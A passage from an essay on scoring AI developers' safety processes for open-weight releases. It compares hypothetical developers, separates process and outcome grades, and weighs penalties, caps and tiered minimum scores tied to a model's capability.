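A's 81% gives the public good reason to think that A knows how dangerous its model is and has told the truth about it. It doesn't mean the release was safe, because A has raised the best available score by 15 points. B's 5% shows that B took almost no care, but its model gives people little they couldn't already get. Someone who read the ratings as measures of safety would wrongly conclude that A's release was the safer one.

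B's score is still a useful warning. If B behaves the same way when it builds a model as capable as A's, nobody will know how dangerous the model is until people have downloaded it.

### Combining process and outcome

The simplest solution is to publish separate grades for process and outcome. A would get a high grade for process and a low one for outcome, and B would get the reverse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that compares ten models, plays down its own ranking because its combined safety score mixes how models behave with what their developers disclose. But a company can advertise only the better of two separate grades, so a rater should always show them side by side.

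Raters who still want a single process total need to stop a developer from making up for a missing test with easier work. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* takes between 4% and 10% off a country's score if its government has used AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. The penalty is meant to keep strengths elsewhere from offsetting such failures, but it is too small to do so reliably. A country with 80 points and the maximum penalty would score 72, still ahead of a country with 70 points and no penalty.

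A cap is stricter than a percentage penalty. If A had never tested a modified model, it would lose 3 points and score 14 out of 21, or 67%. A 10% penalty would lower this to 60%, which still looks respectable. Capping the score at 40% for any developer that hasn't run this test would make the gap obvious. To prevent superficial tests from lifting the cap, the rater could require developers to publish their method and results.

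A rater also has to decide what to do when there is no evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes an index of how far AI providers involve the public, calculates one score from known answers only and a lower bound that counts unknowns as zero. A developer that discloses one excellent practice out of seven and nothing else scores 100% on the first but only 14% on the second. For safety-critical uses, the paper recommends the lower bound, along with minimum scores in each area and a minimum share of questions answered. This suits open-weight releases, because ignoring unknowns would reward developers for withholding information.

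A fixed cap would be unfair to the maker of a tiny model, which may not need an expensive test. The demands should instead rise with capability, as in this illustration:

| Modified model's dangerous ability | Minimum scores |
|---|---|
| Clearly below existing open models | 1 for marginal risk |
| Close to the best open model | 2 for testing and marginal risk, 1 for a threshold |
| Above every existing open model | 3 for testing and marginal risk, 2 for a threshold and staging |

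A meets the highest standard. B fails the lowest, but could meet it by naming a more capable open model and publishing a few comparative scores. C has no threshold, so it would pass if its model were weak and fail if its model were close to the best. Passing means only that the developer's process was adequate for such a model, so A would still get a poor outcome grade.

The main difficulty is deciding which row applies. Developers have a reason to understate their models' abilities, and a model may be weak in biology but exceptional at hacking. The rater should therefore choose the row separately for each subject, using outside tests of a modified version of the model where they exist. If no such tests exist and the model does well on general tests, the stricter row is safer until the developer or an outside group provides better evidence.
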